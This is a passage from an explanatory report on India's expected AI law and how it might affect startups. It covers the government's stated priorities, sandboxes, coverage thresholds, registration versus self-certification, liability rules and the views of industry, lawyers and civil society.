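A law is unlikely before late 2027. Parliament passed the DPDP Act about nine months after the government published the final draft bill, but the government had already spent years on it and abandoned several versions. Nadkarni suggests that the government may instead include the AI law in its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. That would probably take longer, because it would reopen arguments about safe harbour.

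### What the government has said about its content

Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point" in his 8 October speech, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and skills. On 23 October he said human oversight should cover AI systems and their use. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them.

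The officials who spoke to Aryan in April expected the framework to apply to every company offering AI tools in India and to limit what products may do. Vaishnaw's reported remarks in October were narrower. Universal coverage is therefore a possibility for founders to consider, but the government has not announced it as its position.

Psychological harm is the most surprising item on the minister's list. A startup that sells a companion chatbot has no AI-specific duty to notice that a user is suicidal, but a new law could create one. It could also require protections for children, which members of Parliament have already proposed for online platforms. One bill would make platforms anticipate risks to children and reduce them through design, although Nadkarni does not expect Parliament to take it up.

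The courts are ahead of the government on human oversight. On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders because they relied on precedents that AI had invented. It told the Bar Council of India to form a committee on disciplinary rules for lawyers who cite such cases. Customers of startups that sell legal research software are likely to want links to the original judgments, whatever the new law requires.

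The reported list did not include copyright, even though MeitY's committee had suggested amending copyright law to allow large-scale training. An amendment has been less urgent for developers since 24 July, when the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. The court provisionally found that storing ANI's articles for training fell within the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception. The final judgment could still differ, so startups have reason to keep records of where their data came from.

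#### The "techno-legal" approach

Vaishnaw repeated that law alone cannot regulate AI and that India needs a "techno-legal" solution. MeitY's committee described such solutions as a way to carry out policy through "verifiable methods". In practice, a law would set a duty and companies would meet part of it with a technical tool. The rule that generation tools must embed metadata in deepfakes already works this way.

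Suppose the law required recruitment software to pass a standard test for bias before each release. The company would run each version on the same set of applications and compare how often it shortlisted different groups. If the software shortlisted 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 equally qualified women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.6. If the law required a ratio of at least 0.8, the company could not release that version until it fixed the problem.

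An automated test like this costs little to repeat, which suits a small company that updates its product often. But it covers only the groups and job types in the test set, and a company could tune its software to pass. This kind of testing would help startups most if the government, which is already funding 13 projects on bias, privacy, deepfake detection and similar problems, supplied the tools free. If the law instead named a commercial product or an expensive standard, small companies would have to pay for it.

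#### What industry would do

Vaishnaw said that industry would have to take "the primary responsibility" for AI's risks and undertake the bulk of the regulations, Business Standard reported. He may have meant that companies would write their own codes of practice, perhaps with legal backing, or only that companies, not the government, would do the work of complying.

Startups might prefer industry codes because engineers who know the products would help write them. But a ten-person startup lacks the policy staff that large companies can send to months of meetings, so it could end up bound by a code that its own model supplier drafted.

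### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator relaxes some of its rules. The company and the regulator use the trial to learn whether the product works and whether the rules still make sense. When the trial ends, the company must comply with the full rules or stop offering the product, unless the regulator changes the rules.

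The officials quoted in April used the word "sandbox" loosely, speaking of boundaries and sandboxes that AI products "must not overstep", which sounds more like a restriction than a relaxation. MeitY's committee used the word in its usual sense and scheduled pilots for the medium term, after the new institutions were in place.

India's financial regulators already run sandboxes. The RBI's, which dates from 2019, accepts companies with a net worth of at least ₹1 million (about $12,000), so young startups can qualify. An applicant describes its product, the rules it wants relaxed and the limits of the test. The RBI screens the application, agrees on the test design, supervises the trial and evaluates the results. These stages take about nine months. The RBI can relax requirements such as those on a company's track record or financial soundness, but not those on customer privacy, identity checks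 or the security of payments.

SEBI's sandbox is harder for startups to use because it admits only SEBI-registered firms, so an unregistered startup must partner with one. IRDAI's sandbox is open to both insurers and companies outside insurance.

A few startups have benefited from these trials. In the RBI's first round, on retail payments, 32 companies applied and six entered the test phase. All six completed it, with products such as voice and offline payments. The RBI found the products acceptable for banks and other regulated firms to adopt, provided they met the normal rules. That finding is a valuable reference for an unknown company, but it doesn't grant a licence or guarantee customers.

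Sandboxes can also help companies that never enter them. Insurers used IRDAI's sandbox to test car insurance priced by how far the customer drives, and in 2022 IRDAI let all general insurers offer it as an add-on. A startup that made driving-data software could then sell to any of them.

AI startups often have several regulators, which would create a problem for an AI sandbox that these schemes mostly avoid. Suppose the company behind the voice assistant for lenders wanted to test calls without a spoken AI disclosure at the start. The RBI could approve the trial, but it can't relax MeitY's labelling rules or the DPDP Act. A new law could create a sandbox that relaxes several authorities' rules at once. The Telecommunications Act, 2023 already expressly allows the government to create sandboxes for telecoms.

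In EY's *What India's AI governance guidelines mean for businesses* (2025), Rajnish Gupta, a partner at the consultancy, supports sandboxes for high-impact AI if they are transparent, do not discriminate and keep a level playing field. The last condition is hard to meet. If only one of two competing lending startups gets into a sandbox, it can sign customers for nine months under lighter rules while its rival waits. Publishing the results and admitting new companies continuously would reduce this advantage.

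### How the design would affect small firms

MeitY has not published any proposal on which companies the law would cover or how they would show compliance. These choices could matter more to a startup than the list of topics.

#### Which companies have duties

The law could base a company's duties on its size, its model's capability or what its product does. The table applies each approach to four invented startups.

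| Startup | Duties by size | Duties by model capability | Duties by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, voice-cloning app | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, because of impersonation |
| Twelve people, credit scores for banks | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| 150 people, recipe app with 8 million users, built on a frontier model | Covered | Exempt if only the model's maker has duties | Exempt |
| 60 people, training a large general model | Possibly exempt | Covered if the model is above the threshold | Depends on what customers do with it |

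A size threshold is the simplest to apply. India already uses one for social media, where extra duties start at 5 million users. A threshold for AI would spare most startups the cost of audits and reports, but it would also exempt the voice-cloning app, which could do far more damage than the recipe app. It might also discourage growth. If a ₹1 million annual audit became compulsory at a turnover of ₹100 million, a company just below that level might delay a contract until the next financial year.

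Capability is harder to measure, so laws often use the amount of computing in training as a substitute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The earlier example of 64 GPUs running for 30 days would fall far short. If each GPU managed 400 trillion calculations a second, the total would be:

64 × 2,592,000 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.6 × 10²²

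That is about 1/150 of the European threshold. A similar threshold in India would therefore exempt nearly every startup, provided the law did not count the computing that someone else had used to train the original model. If the law did count it, a startup that spent a weekend adapting a very large open model could have the same duties as the company that built it. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing.

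Duties based on use would follow the risk most closely. They would also fit the Guidelines' stated preference for having sector regulators regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. They would be hard on small companies in lending and health, which already have the most paperwork. A startup with a general product would have to monitor how customers used it. If it sold document-reading software to a shop and a hospital, the duties might apply only to the hospital's version, and the startup would then have to maintain two versions or apply the stricter standard to both.

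A law that combines duties based on how AI is used with lighter paperwork for small companies might work best for startups. The framework for all AI companies that officials suggested in April would be the most expensive option for them unless it included similar provisions.

#### Registration or self-certification

Under a registration system, a company would file details of its product with an authority. This might take a day or two if filing were enough, but could take months if the company had to wait for approval. If each update needed a 30-day approval, a startup that updates its software weekly could release only about 12 updates a year.

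MeitY has already shown how an informal approval system can arise. In July 2026 it gave WhatsApp three days to explain why its new usernames should not lead to action under the safe-harbour rules, and asked it to hold the Indian launch until a consultation ended. Nadkarni reported questions about whether safe harbour had become a way to approve products before launch. A startup whose next funding round depends on a launch may not survive a delay that a company of WhatsApp's size can. Even a law that gave the government some power to stop launches would be an improvement if it defined exactly when that power applied.

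With self-certification, a company would test its product against a published standard, sign a declaration that it complied and keep the evidence. This would be much faster than waiting for approval, and recognised startups can already self-certify compliance with several labour and environmental laws. But a founder who signed a false declaration might face a penalty, and a bank or hospital would probably still ask for independent evidence. Startups that sell low-risk products to consumers would therefore benefit most.

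#### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose a startup adapts a large company's model into a chatbot for a clinic, and the chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. A court awards the patient ₹5 million, which is more than the startup's government grant.

If the law placed liability on whoever deploys the system, it would need to define whether that is the startup or the clinic, since the clinic chose to use the chatbot on patients and the startup put the model to medical use. If the startup counted as the deployer, it would need insurance or a promise from its supplier to share the cost, and small customers rarely get such a promise from a large AI company.

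If the law placed liability on the model's maker, the startup would face less legal risk at first. The maker might then raise prices, ban medical uses or refuse to serve India. The law might also treat a startup that fine-tunes a model as the model's maker. The rule would be worst for Indian startups that release open models, because they can't see who is using their models or stop dangerous uses.

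Graded liability, which MeitY's committee recommended, would divide the ₹5 million among the companies according to what each did and could have foreseen. This is the fairest approach but the least predictable, and the startup might pay lawyers for years before learning that its share was 20%. Clear rules on what counts as enough care, such as a specified set of medical tests, would help small companies more than a general promise of fairness.

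### Views on a law

Founders have no text of the law to react to yet. Their criticism of the March 2024 advisory is the best guide to what they would oppose. They objected that it was vague and could stop them from launching products. Those objections would apply to a badly written law, but not to one that sets clear duties and lets companies launch without permission.

Nasscom, the industry association, has tended to favour voluntary measures, and in 2024 it published its own guidance for developers on responsible AI. It will probably want a law to require few approvals.

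EY's *AI governance guidelines* makes the clearest case for waiting. It welcomes a "wait and watch" approach because AI changes quickly and unpredictably. A national database of AI incidents would let the government base its rules on actual rather than hypothetical harm. This is a good argument against writing technical details into an Act. It is a weaker argument against passing any Act, because the database was still only a plan when EY made the argument, and officials learn little by waiting if nobody collects the evidence.

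Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, thinks a central law could help industry by giving "some structure and clarity" to a growing collection of principles, sector requirements and court decisions, if it did not slow innovation. IAPP recorded doubts about the scope and legality of MeitY's 2024 advisories, and a law could settle some of these doubts by stating what the ministry may demand and from whom.

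In Newswav's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*, the lawyer Pavan Duggal calls for a dedicated law because he considers the IT Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and does not think the DPDP Act fills the gap. "Thoroughly" is too strong, since MeitY has used the IT Act to regulate deepfakes and courts order platforms to remove them. But he is right that the two Acts leave important questions open, including who is liable for a chatbot's bad advice.

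Civil society groups are concerned about both how the government writes the law and what the law contains. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, objected that MeitY first allowed only 20 days for comments on its draft AI guidelines, which the group considered far too short for meaningful participation. It wanted a more transparent approach anchored in the constitution. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International opposed the spring 2026 draft IT Rules because they would widen government control over speech. An AI law with vague powers over "harmful" output would raise the same objection.

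A short consultation would also hurt startups. A large company can give the paper to its legal department on the first day, while a founder might hear about it a week later and have to choose between writing a response and meeting a customer's deadline.

### Whether AIGEG helped to write the paper

There is no public evidence that AIGEG or TPEC had any role in the consultation paper. The officials who spoke in April only predicted that AIGEG would push for a legal framework, and Vaishnaw assigned the paper to his own department. Business Standard's report of his October speech mentions AIGEG only as background.

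Krishnan, who announced the start of drafting in July, has a post on each body, so he could still have shown both a draft in private.

If the ministries on AIGEG have already agreed on the paper, its proposals are more likely to end up in a bill, and a founder's comments on them will be worth the effort. If MeitY wrote it alone, another ministry could still object after the consultation closes, and startups might have to respond to a very different draft.
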